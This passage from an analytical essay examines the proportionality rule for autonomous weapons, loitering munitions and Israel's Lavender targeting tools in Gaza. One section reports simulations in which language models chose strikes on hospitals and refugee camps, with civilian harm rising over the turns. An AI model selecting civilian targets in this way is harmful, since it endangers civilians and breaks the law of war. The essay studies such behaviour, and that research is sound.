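That holds if H is greater than about 1.04 × L, so the attack passes if an hour's shortage of shells in one battery is worth slightly more than one resident's life. The planner has accounted for the probability, the duration and the number of people, but still has to decide how to weigh the shortage against a life.

A utilitarian could try to answer it by counting the soldiers whom the battery would otherwise have killed, so that lives are compared with lives. But forecasting those deaths is difficult for a single lorry and harder for an advantage such as control of a road. The calculation would also differ from the law. A consistent utilitarian would count the enemy driver's life, while the proportionality rule counts only harm to civilians and civilian objects. They would also count a small chance of ending the war sooner, although the treaty excludes such indirect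 gains.

Winter's version of the test is also stricter than the treaty's. He reads the rule as requiring the gain to outweigh the harm, whereas the treaty forbids only harm that is "excessive". An attack whose harm slightly exceeded its gain would fail his test but might still be lawful. This may not trouble him, since he hopes that states will write the algorithms to hold autonomous weapons to a stricter standard than current law does.

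Winter proposes a form of calculation in which governments would have to state the numbers openly. He leaves the numbers out, which is reasonable because he does not try to specify the final algorithms. Governments could argue about a published value for H more easily than about an officer's intuition. But they would still have to choose that value, and they would have no particular utilitarian reason to choose one figure over another until they had agreed on whose welfare counts and how to forecast it.

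### What language models change

Arkin's governor can use only the facts that its designers thought to define. Suppose an intelligence officer learns that the enemy has postponed its offensive until Thursday because of a fuel shortage. The governor has no input for this information, so a person has to read it, work out that the shells matter less tonight, and lower the rating from 5 to 2.

A language model, software trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply, can process the officer's report as written. It can generate an assessment that the postponement reduces the advantage of striking tonight, and compare that with a second report that the residents have left. It may also help with scenes that older software could not interpret. Wagner imagines soldiers about to enter a family's compound when two boys carrying kirpans, Sikh ceremonial daggers, run towards them after a ball.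 Their father runs after them, shouting in a language the soldiers do not know. A program that matches shapes and speeds could record three threats, two of them with blades. Wagner thought in 2012 that telling such a scene from a real threat was far beyond robotics. A language model given a fair description of the scene can at least suggest the innocent explanation.

A machine can now take in the kind of context on which military advantage depends, so one old obstacle has shrunk, but the other has not. A model that rated the lorry's importance from 1 to 5 would perform the officer's task in Arkin's scheme, but its rating would reflect patterns in its training and the wording of its instructions, neither of which has legal authority.

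Armed forces are already buying such software for planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American contracts with Scale AI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. One is for Thunderforge, a prototype decision-support system that drafts operational plans and tests them in automated war games. The system keeps a human in the loop, but the models' tendencies still matter because a hurried planner may choose only from the options the software offers.

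### Which targets the models chose

Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, ran 90 simulated air wars to see which targets language models would pick. He tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1, with 30 simulations each. In every simulation, one model played all six fictional countries for 14 turns. On each turn, a country could take three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. A separate program then summarised what had happened before the next turn began. The opening crisis differed only in its setting, which was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

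Half of the 30 actions were strikes. Five were on military targets such as airbases, five on dual-use objects such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian target a casualty value by averaging the civilian deaths in three similar real attacks. The values ranged from 5 for a bridge to 30 for a railway station, and from 64 for a commercial airport to 221 for a residential area of a city.

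He then counted the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets, and averaged their casualty values:

| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Average casualty value, turns 1–4 | Average casualty value, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
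| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

All three models attacked civilian targets in some simulations. LLaMA-3.1 was clearly more likely to do so than the other two, but the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 could be due to chance, as could all the differences in dual-use strikes. Drinkall concludes that an army choosing a model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept, and his figures support this for the choice between LLaMA-3.1 and the other two.

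Civilian strikes were a small share of the models' actions. Six countries taking three actions a turn for 14 turns make up to 252 actions per simulation, and even LLaMA-3.1 used fewer than 2% of them on civilian targets. Even a small share is serious when the targets include hospitals, but it does mean that the models were not attacking at random. Drinkall also warns that the models may have been more aggressive because half the actions on their list were strikes. He had no human players for comparison, and all three models are now old.

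The casualty values rose over time because the models picked more targets where many people die. Each target had a fixed value, so the models were not accepting more deaths for the same target. Drinkall describes the change as a growing tolerance for civilian harm, which may be right. Another possible explanation is that the summaries the models received described an increasingly violent war, and the models continued the pattern.

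These simulations barely test proportionality. A strike on a refugee camp is unlawful because the target is civilian, so there is no need to compare harm with advantage. The typical proportionality case is a military target with civilians nearby, but Drinkall assigned no casualty value to his military targets and no military value to any target. A model that bombed a power station to stop an invasion would therefore get the same score as one that bombed it for no reason.

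### Knowing the rule and applying it consistently

A model that can recite Article 51(5)(b) has shown that the text was in its training data. That is the least of three abilities that a commander would need from it, and the easiest to demonstrate. In Drinkall's simulations, the models chose targets that the much simpler rule against attacking civilians puts off limits. (Strictly speaking, as he notes, only humans can break that rule, because the law is addressed to people.)

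In an earlier benchmark, Mavi and colleagues (2025) gave models plainly unlawful orders and counted how often the models refused. Drinkall thinks this test is useful but insufficient, since much of war falls between the clearly lawful and the clearly unlawful. For example, a model that refuses to bomb a hospital may still misjudge a strike on a lorry parked next to one.

The second ability is to give a plausible answer to a particular case. In an easy case, such as the lorry on the quiet front, a good model would probably say that killing twenty residents for it would be excessive, and give reasons a military lawyer would recognise. But lawyers would find several answers plausible in a hard case, including opposite ones, so a fluent justification is weak evidence that the model would judge the next case the same way.

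The third is to keep the answer the same when only irrelevant details change. A tester could rename the town, mention the residents before the shells instead of after, or write "20 persons" for "twenty people". If the verdict changes, it depends on something other than the law.

Drinkall varied only one detail of this kind, the setting of the war. It made no reliable difference to how often the models attacked civilian targets, but it did affect dual-use strikes. Compared with an otherwise identical crisis in the South China Sea, Gemini-2.5 chose 1.82 times as many in the Middle East, and LLaMA-3.1 chose 1.48 times as many in Eastern Europe. Drinkall cautions that he could have missed smaller effects because he ran only ten simulations for each model in each region.

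Arkin's governor would pass such a test, since it always gives the same output for the same inputs. Language models often do not, which is one reason Drinkall ran each of his 30 times. An engineer might therefore combine the two, letting a language model read the intelligence reports and rate the target's necessity while the governor applies a fixed table to the rating. People could then inspect the table and argue about it. The rating would be the weak point, because the model might read the same reports twice and rate the lorry 4 the first time and 5 the second. The governor would then block the strike that kills twenty residents after the first rating and permit it after the second.

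## Loitering weapons and attacks judged before the target is known

Arkin meant his governor to check an attack once the robot had found a target. Some weapons already in service find and strike targets without that check, so whoever launches them has to judge proportionality beforehand, without knowing what they will hit. The clearest examples are certain loitering munitions, which are small aircraft that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it.

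### The Harpy and two newer drones

The Israeli Harpy attacks air-defence radars. *HARPY* (2025), a brochure from its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it "fully autonomous". A crew launches it from a canister on land or on a ship, and it circles over a search area while its seeker scans for radar signals. When the seeker detects one of the right kind, the Harpy dives at the source and explodes. IAI advertises that crews can launch it "without prior intelligence on the target's location".

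The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper, calls the stored description of a target a "target profile", such as a radar signature or the shape and speed of a type of military vehicle. After a person activates the weapon, anything its sensors match to the profile can trigger a strike. A drone that only keeps following a target a person picked is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition.

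Radars are among the easiest targets for a weapon like this. A military radar is a military objective by its nature, whatever its crew is doing that day, and few civilian objects resemble one. But the seeker detects transmissions and cannot detect people, so a Harpy would dive at a radar in a market square just as it would at one on a bare hill. Missions last up to nine hours, according to the vendor Palladyne AI, so a Harpy launched at two in the morning could still be circling at eleven. In the earlier market example, the expected deaths would rise from about 2 to 24 between those hours.

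The Harop, a larger version of the Harpy, avoids much of this problem. The aviation news service FlightGlobal reports that the Harop carries a camera and a satellite link, so an operator can select the target at any time during its six hours in the air.

Newer drones use machine learning to recognise targets by sight. In January 2026, a small drone found several objects on a snow-covered test range in Sweden, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and dropped an explosive charge on it. According to InternetUA's *Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль і вразив її* (2026), a pilot stood by but never took over. People had defined the mission, set its limits and pressed the start button. Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) reports that the drone also needed a map drawn by people. The defence company BAE Systems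 supplied the drone and Scaleout Systems the software. BAE's press release about the event does not mention the hit, so the published account may come mainly from Scaleout.

Unlike the Harpy, the Swedish drone made a crude assessment of military advantage by ranking targets by value. The ranking identified the most valuable target on the range, but it could not show how many civilian deaths, if any, attacking that target would justify.

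A strike in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 may be a combat example of an attack judged before the target was known. A small Russian drone exploded at a petrol station and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Ukrainian commanders and investigators concluded that its operators had sent it to the general area and that it had then selected a target by itself, most likely the propane tanks. Investigators found small Nvidia computers and a lack of communication antennas in the wreckage of this and other drones. Without an antenna, nobody could have steered the drone at the end of its flight, but its operators may still have loaded a picture of that particular station before launch. The findings also come from only one side in the war.

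Drones like this still seem to be the exception, at least on the Ukrainian side. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, describes a target lock feature that lets a drone finish an attack after losing contact with its operator, but a person has already chosen the target, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*.

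### What the user does not know at launch

According to the ICRC, the central difficulty is that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose which object will trigger a strike, and probably will not know when or where it will happen or whom it will affect. Without knowing the time and place, the user cannot estimate how many civilians will be nearby. At the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, that number depended on who had stopped there at that moment. Without knowing the particular target, the user cannot assess the military advantage either, because two identical radars may differ in military value.

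All attackers work with some uncertainty. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) explain in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a report for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, that with autonomous weapons, lawyers have to ask whether the attacker can foresee what the weapon will hit. This is in addition to the main debate about other weapons, which is how far an attacker must foresee indirect harm, such as the effects of a power cut.

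The ICRC's answer starts from the principle that the law of war binds people, so a person must judge whether an attack is lawful. Because the weapon can strike without further human intervention once activated, the ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation and that the person activating it must make the judgement by then. That person cannot know which of many possible strikes will happen, so all of them must comply with the law, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. The user must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes, such as a market opening in the morning. The ICRC finds a precedent in a 1996 protocol on landmines, which applies several of the rules on attacks when a soldier lays the mine, rather than when somebody steps on it.

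This standard need not rule out every weapon that operates near civilians. If a weapon could reliably identify disproportionate strikes and abort them, those strikes would no longer be possible. States disagree about how far the law allows users to rely on a weapon to do this. Bruun and colleagues report apparent agreement that people may use autonomous functions to inform and carry out parts of their legal judgements, but no agreement on the limits. The question does not arise for the Harpy, because its radar seeker cannot detect bystanders.

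It is also unclear how unlikely an unlawful strike must be before the user may ignore it. The law sets no maximum failure rate for weapons. Some states and experts have suggested that the user should be "reasonably certain" of the effects or have "sufficient assurance", but a commander cannot tell from either phrase whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unlawful strike is acceptable.

### Why the average is misleading

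A chance of one in twenty is surely high enough to matter, yet it can disappear in an average. Suppose a commander is about to send a radar-hunting drone over a district. (These numbers are invented.) In 95% of the possible strikes, the drone hits a radar in open country and harms nobody. In the other 5%, it hits a radar beside a busy market and kills 40 people. The commander has decided that destroying one radar would justify at most 5 civilian deaths. The average harm is:

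0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 40 = 2

Nineteen in twenty of the possible strikes kill nobody, and one in twenty kills 40 people, eight times the limit of 5. The launch appears proportionate because the average is 2 deaths, well below the limit, even though none of the possible strikes kills 2 people.

The average is low only because it mixes the strike beside the market with nineteen harmless ones. Anybody who saw the radar there would expect about 40 deaths and call off the strike. An attacker could make almost any massacre look proportionate by averaging in this way. Someone could defend the average by pointing out that the treaty bans attacks whose harm "may be expected" to be excessive, and that staffs already report averages, such as the estimate of 24 deaths for the market bomb. But that estimate averaged over the possible effects of a bomb on a known market, whereas here the commander does not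 know which attack the drone will make.

The average also hides what happens when an army repeats the launch. If it sends out twenty of these drones and their strikes are independent, the chance that at least one hits the market is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Even a commander who accepted averages would need to know how often the drone would find the radar beside the market. If that happened 12.5% of the time instead of 5%, the average would reach the limit of 5. The enemy could raise the percentage within a day by moving more radars into the town. The radar crews also influence when a strike happens by choosing when to transmit.

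On the ICRC's reading, the commander has to rule out a strike at the market rather than average its expected harm with that of the other possible strikes. The commander could draw the search area to exclude the market, or end the mission before the market opens. The military disadvantage is that the radar by the market may survive.

### One attack or twenty

If the law treats all twenty strikes as one attack, the expected harm is 20 × 2 = 40 deaths. If destroying each radar justifies 5 deaths, destroying all twenty justifies 100, so the expected harm is well below the limit and the attack is proportionate. Blinding a whole air-defence system may also be worth more than destroying twenty separate radars. If the law treats each strike as a separate attack, the strike by the market is disproportionate, with 40 deaths against a limit of 5.

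Lawyers and governments have not settled what counts as an attack. In a 2019 submission quoted by Bruun and colleagues, the United States said that a single firing may be only part of an attack and that activating a weapon may not be an attack at all. At a workshop that Bruun and colleagues held in Stockholm in 2022, some experts argued that "every shot is an attack". Each new attack requires a new legal assessment, so an army that counts fewer attacks has fewer assessments to make. The American view also makes it harder to identify when a person must assess an autonomous weapon's strikes, because nobody needs to do anything after activating it.

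The ICRC takes a position between these two. It accepts that an army may send loitering weapons against radars as part of a larger attack on the enemy's air defences, and may consider that larger aim when it assesses each strike's military advantage. But the army must still judge whether each strike is proportionate. If the larger aim raised the number of civilian deaths that destroying one radar could justify from 5 to 10, the strike beside the market would still be far over the limit. If the strikes have no common objective, as when drones spend a week hitting whatever armoured vehicles they find, the army must assess each strike's advantage separately.

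The ICRC's position seems the most defensible of the three. Under it, an attacker can take into account that destroying twenty radars may be worth more than the sum of the individual strikes, but cannot use nineteen harmless strikes to justify one that kills far too many civilians. However, it works only if the user can foresee the possible strikes well enough to judge each of them, and advance judgements are meant for cases where the user cannot.

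### Places without civilians

Zając accepts that no software will reliably judge whether civilian harm is excessive in the foreseeable future. He asks when people could make that judgement in advance instead, and offers three solutions. The simplest is to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians. He thinks this covers most fighting at sea, nearly all fighting in the air, and some fighting in deserts, jungles, polar regions and fortified zones.

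The ICRC reports that armies already use autonomous weapons mostly where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out, and it wants a treaty to make this practice compulsory. If the district in the example contained no market, the commander would not need a limit of 5 or any other number, and experts' disagreement about what counts as excessive would not matter.

The difficulty is keeping the area empty. Refugees may walk into it overnight, and few places are always free of civilians, as Schmitt and Thurnher point out in *Out of the Loop* (2013). They argue that such a weapon must be able to stay within a set area, and arguably within a set time as well. The weapon also has to reach the area. An expert quoted by the Ukrainian news agency UNN in *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could turn a drone against civilians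 or its own side's troops. The solution also does not help in a city, where civilians are almost always present.

Zając replies that precautions could often remove the danger even near civilians. Because a machine is expendable, it can move close to its target, use a small weapon and wait for the enemy to shoot first. These precautions may suit a ground robot with a gun better than a loitering munition, which destroys itself in its only attack. Using a small weapon does not always remove the danger either, since the drone in Zaporizhzhia was small and three people still died.

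### Judgements with an expiry date

Zając's second solution is for a commander to choose a specific target and decide beforehand how much civilian harm would be acceptable. The commander might order an attack on a railway junction and set a limit of ten civilian deaths. The weapon would estimate the harm when it arrived and attack only if the estimate was within the limit. Zając sees no moral difference between this weapon and a pilot carrying out the same orders, except that a pilot might want the strike to go ahead and so have a motive to lower the estimate.

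This removes much of the uncertainty, because the commander knows what the weapon will strike and where. The remaining problem is that the target's importance may change before the strike, so Zając gives each judgement an "expiry date" that depends on the target. A rail link will probably be just as important tomorrow, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may lose its importance within an hour.

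An expiry date works only if the commander can predict how long the situation will last. Suppose a commander decides at nine in the evening that the ammunition lorry justifies up to twenty deaths, because the enemy will attack at dawn. At midnight the enemy postpones the offensive. If jamming prevents the army from contacting the weapon, the weapon will still attack at two under the old limit. Zając answers that a pilot or submarine crew out of radio contact would also act on outdated orders, and that this would be no more criminal when a machine does it. He may be right about blame, but an army that expects jamming can foresee that it will be unable to correct the limit, and on the ICRC's reading it has to allow for foreseeable changes before launch.

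In a city, the weapon's estimate of the harm is also likely to be poor. A camera above a building cannot count the people inside, and the staff who planned the 2017 Mosul strike did not know there were civilians in the building it hit. The limit of ten would offer little protection if the weapon estimated two deaths for a building with a hundred people in the cellar.

### A price for each type of target

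Neither solution would let an army send a weapon to hunt for unknown targets near civilians. Zając proposes a "price tag" for that purpose. Every few days, commanders and their staff would decide how many civilian deaths the destruction of a typical tank, say, would justify in one sector of the front. The weapon would then apply this number to every tank it found there.

Schmitt and Thurnher had proposed nearly the same thing a decade earlier. They suggested programming the weapon with a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target, after a person had judged that this level generally satisfies the proportionality rule. They said the preset value must be either very conservative or adjustable. They considered one civilian death per tank generally reasonable during intense fighting. They would expect a commander not to use a weapon with a fixed value if the commander thought that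 destroying a tank would not justify even one death.

In the market example, a preset value of 1 would solve the problem of the average if the weapon could estimate harm accurately. It would predict 40 deaths beside the market and not attack, so no strike it carried out would kill more than one person. The same value would be useless in a Harpy, because its radar seeker could not detect when a strike would exceed it.

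A low value also makes the disagreement among experts matter less. The two officers in the earlier example, who would accept 2 and 15 deaths for the same lorry, could both approve a weapon with a limit of 1. Zając argues similarly against the legal scholar Louise Doswald-Beck, who has said that nobody can say how many civilians a factory is worth. He agrees that no exact figure exists, but thinks reasonable people would usually regard a hundred deaths as excessive for a tank and one death as acceptable.

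A harder objection, from Wagner, is that nobody can determine in advance the value of destroying a radar at a particular moment. Zając replies that people must be able to do so at least some hours ahead, because otherwise armed forces could not use artillery or torpedoes, which also take time to reach their targets. The comparison is weak because a gunner normally knows what the shell is supposed to hit, and the shell lands soon after firing, whereas a Harpy may search for nine hours for a radar that nobody has located.

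Zając has a better reply, at least for tanks. Destroying a working tank nearly always weakens the enemy to some extent, and the value assigned to a tank in advance would reflect only that minimum. The weapon would ignore any extra advantage, such as the tank's position on an important road, so it would usually attack less often than a human crew.

This holds only as long as the minimum value does not fall. An abandoned tank may be worth almost nothing, and so may a working tank whose crew is about to surrender. Zając accepts that the weapon would probably fail to recognise abandoned tanks, and says the commander must allow for such errors. If a quarter of the tanks matching the profile were abandoned, about a quarter of the strikes would gain almost nothing, and a limit of one civilian death per tank would be too high for those strikes.

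Adjustable values are meant to deal with such changes. Schmitt and Thurnher describe weapons that an operator could reprogram during the flight, and more advanced ones that could adjust the value themselves. Such a weapon might accept more civilian deaths when it found a concentration of tanks, or when a tank was heading towards the front. An operator can reprogram the weapon only while the radio link works. Automatic adjustment depends on what the weapon can observe, and a concentration of tanks might be an assault force or a repair depot. The software would accept more civilian deaths in both cases unless its designers had given it a way to tell them apart.

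In cities, the weapon would also have to account for reverberating effects, such as deaths from a power cut. Zając suggests that staff load the locations of hospitals, power stations and waterworks into the weapon beforehand so that it avoids them. That is sensible for large, fixed buildings, but it would not protect a clinic that moved into a school basement last week unless someone had told the attacker. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves say that an operator breaks the proportionality rule by approving a weapon too imprecise for a city if excessive harm is reasonably likely to result.

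A limit on each strike also doesn't cap the total number of deaths. If drones destroy 300 tanks with a limit of one civilian death per strike, they could kill 300 civilians without ever exceeding the limit. An army can also easily come to treat any limit it fixes in advance as an allowance. A weapon with a limit of one might attack a tank while a cyclist is passing, even though the cyclist would be gone a minute later. The strike would stay within the limit but could still breach the duty to take precautions.

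That duty also applies to the choice of weapon. The ICRC and Schmitt and Thurnher disagree about much else, but both hold that an attacker may have to use a weapon under human control if it would do the same job with less civilian harm. An army that had both the Harpy and the Harop might have to send the Harop against a radar near a market so that an operator could look at the target before the strike, though the operator may be unable to do so if the enemy jams the satellite link.

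## Civilian casualty limits fixed in advance in Gaza

Lavender and the Gospel, two targeting tools that Israel used in its war in Gaza, are decision-support systems and do not fire weapons. The journalists who reported on them and the Israeli military disagree about a great deal, but both say that a person approved each strike. The case is relevant to autonomous weapons because, for strikes in the first weeks of the war, the army had reportedly set in advance how many civilian deaths officers could accept for a whole class of target. Zając's "price tag" would similarly set how many civilian deaths are acceptable when an autonomous weapon attacks any tank.

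### What Lavender and the Gospel do

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings to attack, and Lavender suggests people. Much of the public account of Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, the software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, searched for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The army chose the score at which someone became a potential target, and at one point about 37,000 people were above it. One officer said the army lowered the threshold when it ran short of targets.

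Israel's military, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), denies most of this. The IDF (2024) calls Lavender a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says that a person's inclusion in it cannot by itself make him a target. It says that an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. In a reply to the press, the IDF also denied having an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That is hard to reconcile with footage, obtained by +972 Magazine, of a 2023 lecture by the head of a military data science centre. He described a system that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants, although he too said that humans made the decisions.

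Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, reports a larger New York Times investigation, which included interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials and partly supports each side. Sixteen of them described databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, one of them code-named Lavender, which is close to the IDF's description. But the amount of checking varied, and some officers confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him discussing his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The IDF replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

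### The error rate and the twenty seconds

The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that about 90% belonged to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people it marked, about 3,700 of them were not militants. The rate may well not have held, because the sample was taken at one threshold for marking someone as a militant, and lowering the threshold adds people about whom the software is less certain. One officer said that with a broader definition of a Hamas operative, Lavender began to mark police and civil defence workers.

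The claim that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target comes from the same investigation. The officer who gave this figure was describing one check, listening to the target's voice to make sure he was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check could not catch a common error, in which a militant had given his phone to a son or brother. The officer also said that permission to bomb depended on a separate look at the expected civilian harm, so the 20 seconds do not measure the time spent on proportionality. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) goes further and argues that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were probably incorrect. It argues that the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty commanders required, which was a human choice.

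### The limits

Two of the officers told +972 Magazine that in the first weeks of the war they were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. They said the army several times approved a strike on a battalion or brigade commander that it expected to kill more than 100 civilians. The IDF denies that it approved strikes by category.

Kingsley describes a similar limit in a written order of 7 October 2023, issued hours after Hamas-led attackers had killed up to 1,200 people in Israel and taken roughly 250 hostages. The Israeli military sorts strikes into four levels of risk, which allow up to 0, 5, 10 or 20 civilian deaths. The order made the highest level standard and gave mid-ranking officers the authority to use it. According to the investigation, the rules then changed several times:

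| Date | Reported rule |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | No expected civilian deaths for many strikes, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more |
| 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 in any strike |
| 8 October | Up to 500 a day across all strikes; the army dropped this cap two days later |
| 5 November | Special permission needed above 10 for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat |
| Late January 2024 | Special permission needed for nearly all such strikes, except on the most senior commanders |

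One of the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine remembered the limit falling to 5 after the first week and then rising again. The New York Times chronology does not include this change. The IDF acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, and said that its forces had followed the law throughout.

The order of 7 October let officers apply the limit of 20 to small ammunition stores, tunnel entrances, lookouts and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds, as well as to fighters. According to Kingsley, the monitoring group Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. That was almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere since its founding a decade earlier.

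### What a number per rank leaves out

Rank is a rough guide to military advantage. Losing a brigade commander usually hurts an armed group more than losing one of his riflemen, so a limit that rises with rank makes more sense than a single limit for everyone. But the advantage gained by killing one man can be very different from that gained by killing another of the same rank, even on the same night.

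Suppose that two junior militants are asleep at home, each in a house with 14 civilians. One is due to guide a rocket team into position at dawn. The other has been ill for a month and has no duties. A limit of 15 civilian deaths would permit both strikes, and a limit of 10 would forbid both. No limit based on deaths alone can distinguish between the strikes, because they differ only in their expected military advantage.

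In The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), Sarah Harrison, a former lawyer at the US Department of Defense, says that 15 civilian deaths might sometimes be proportionate, but that no one can set a number for a category of targets and assume it will be lawful in each case. An international law expert at the US State Department told the newspaper that a ratio of 15 to one seemed extreme, especially for low-ranking fighters.

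The timing of the strikes made the problem worse. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described a tracking program called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when a man marked as a target entered his family's home. They said the army preferred to strike then because a man is easier to find at home than anywhere else. But that is also when the most relatives are likely to be around him and when he is least likely to be fighting. If he will spend the next day in a tunnel, the night at home may be the only chance to reach him, and the advantage of striking then is greater. Someone has to check that this is true of the particular man on the night of the strike.

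A limit on expected deaths also takes no account of the chance that a strike will gain nothing. In mid-November 2023, according to Kingsley, the air force tried to kill a money changer seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was. He had left, and the bomb killed two women. A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose officers approve 100 strikes, each on a house with 10 civilians besides the marked man, and that everyone inside dies. Lavender is right about 90 of the men, and 80% of the men are still at home when the bomb falls. (All these figures are invented except the 90%.) The strikes kill 72 militants, 1,000 other residents, and 8 men whom Lavender had marked by mistake:

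(1,000 + 8) ÷ 72 = 14

An officer who believed that he was accepting 10 civilian deaths for each militant would in fact be accepting 14.

### How the army estimated who was at home

Even a well-chosen limit protects civilians only if officers accurately estimate how many are present. According to Kingsley, officers tracking an important target might hack his phone to hear who was with him, or trace the phones of everyone who had lived in the building before the war. This could take more than an hour. For low-ranking militants, they often used a simple model instead. The army had divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with prewar levels to estimate how many residents had stayed. Officers then assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector.

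On 16 November 2023 a strike aimed at a tunnel hit a three-storey house in the Zeitoun district of Gaza City. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. Most of the district was empty by the time of the strike. If four-fifths of its residents had left, which is an invented figure, the model would have predicted about 3 people in the house, and an officer checking that estimate against a limit of 20, or even 5, would have approved the strike. Two survivors told the New York Times that 52 people were there because relatives had moved in from elsewhere, and that at least 42 died.

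Starting in November, American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model, according to two US military officials. Eleven Israeli officers said the army rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, so they had almost no way to learn how inaccurate the model was. The IDF's statement to the newspaper did not address the model.

### A ceiling or an allowance

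The IDF's best defence is that a limit is only a ceiling, like the American casualty cut-off. The limit stops an officer from approving a strike with 25 expected deaths by himself, but he still has to judge each strike below the limit. Harrison's objection does not apply to such a limit. The IDF says its procedures require an assessment of advantage and harm for each specific strike, "and not categorically". The order of 7 October is compatible with that, because it gave officers the authority to risk 20 deaths but did not instruct them to use it.

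The army may also have had a lawful reason to raise the ceiling. A senior officer told Kingsley that the army's leaders believed Israel faced an existential threat, with Hamas fighters still inside the country and an invasion from Lebanon possible. Killing one rifleman may bring a greater military advantage under those conditions than in a quieter war.

Whether officers actually assessed the proportionality of strikes below the ceiling is a factual question. If they did, they must have refused some strikes on junior militants even though the estimate was under the limit. A count of those refusals would do much to settle the dispute. Without one, the main evidence is testimony, and much of it is unfavourable to the IDF. An officer told +972 Magazine that for junior targets the only question was whether the expected civilian harm allowed an attack on the building. Another recalled that when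 the limit fell to 5, attacking became very difficult because the family was often at home. On these accounts, officers approved strikes according to the limit, and approvals rose and fell with it. A third officer said that the principle of proportionality did not exist in practice.

Six people who chose to talk to journalists may not be typical, and at least one of them talked because he thought the policy would endanger Israelis later. Kingsley reports that some commanders tried hard to keep to the usual standards, while a dozen officers recalled colleagues becoming less strict. Five officers also said the army encouraged many of them to propose a certain number of targets each day. Such pressure can lead officers to treat a limit on deaths as an allowance. Schmitt, whom the newspaper consulted, saw the same danger in the cap of 500 deaths a day, which mid-ranking officers might have taken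 as a quota to fill.

The officers told +972 Magazine that the army used unguided bombs on junior militants because it did not want to waste expensive ones on unimportant people. If accurate, this is more damaging than anything they said about the limits, because an army that considers a man too unimportant for an expensive bomb cannot easily argue that killing him justifies the deaths of 15 civilians. The IDF replies that most of its munitions were precision-guided and that its aircraft calculate a release point that makes unguided bombs accurate too. Two officers told the New York Times that the air force was running low on guidance kits by November, which might also explain the choice of bomb but would not make the targets more valuable.

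Later casualty figures do not resolve the matter. In 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* drew on an Israeli intelligence database of militants, which the army confirmed exists. A share of 83% means roughly five civilians for each militant. That is far below the limits of 15 or 20, but it is an average over the whole war up to then, and it can include many strikes that killed only militants and many that killed dozens of civilians. A count of the dead also cannot show what officers expected before each strike, though an investigation of individual strikes could. The IDF told the New York Times in December 2024 that a panel appointed by its chief of staff was examining hundreds of strikes, and nobody had been charged by then.

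### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. A person may fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or may follow its wrong advice. If officers are prone to this bias, a human in the loop offers less protection than it seems to.

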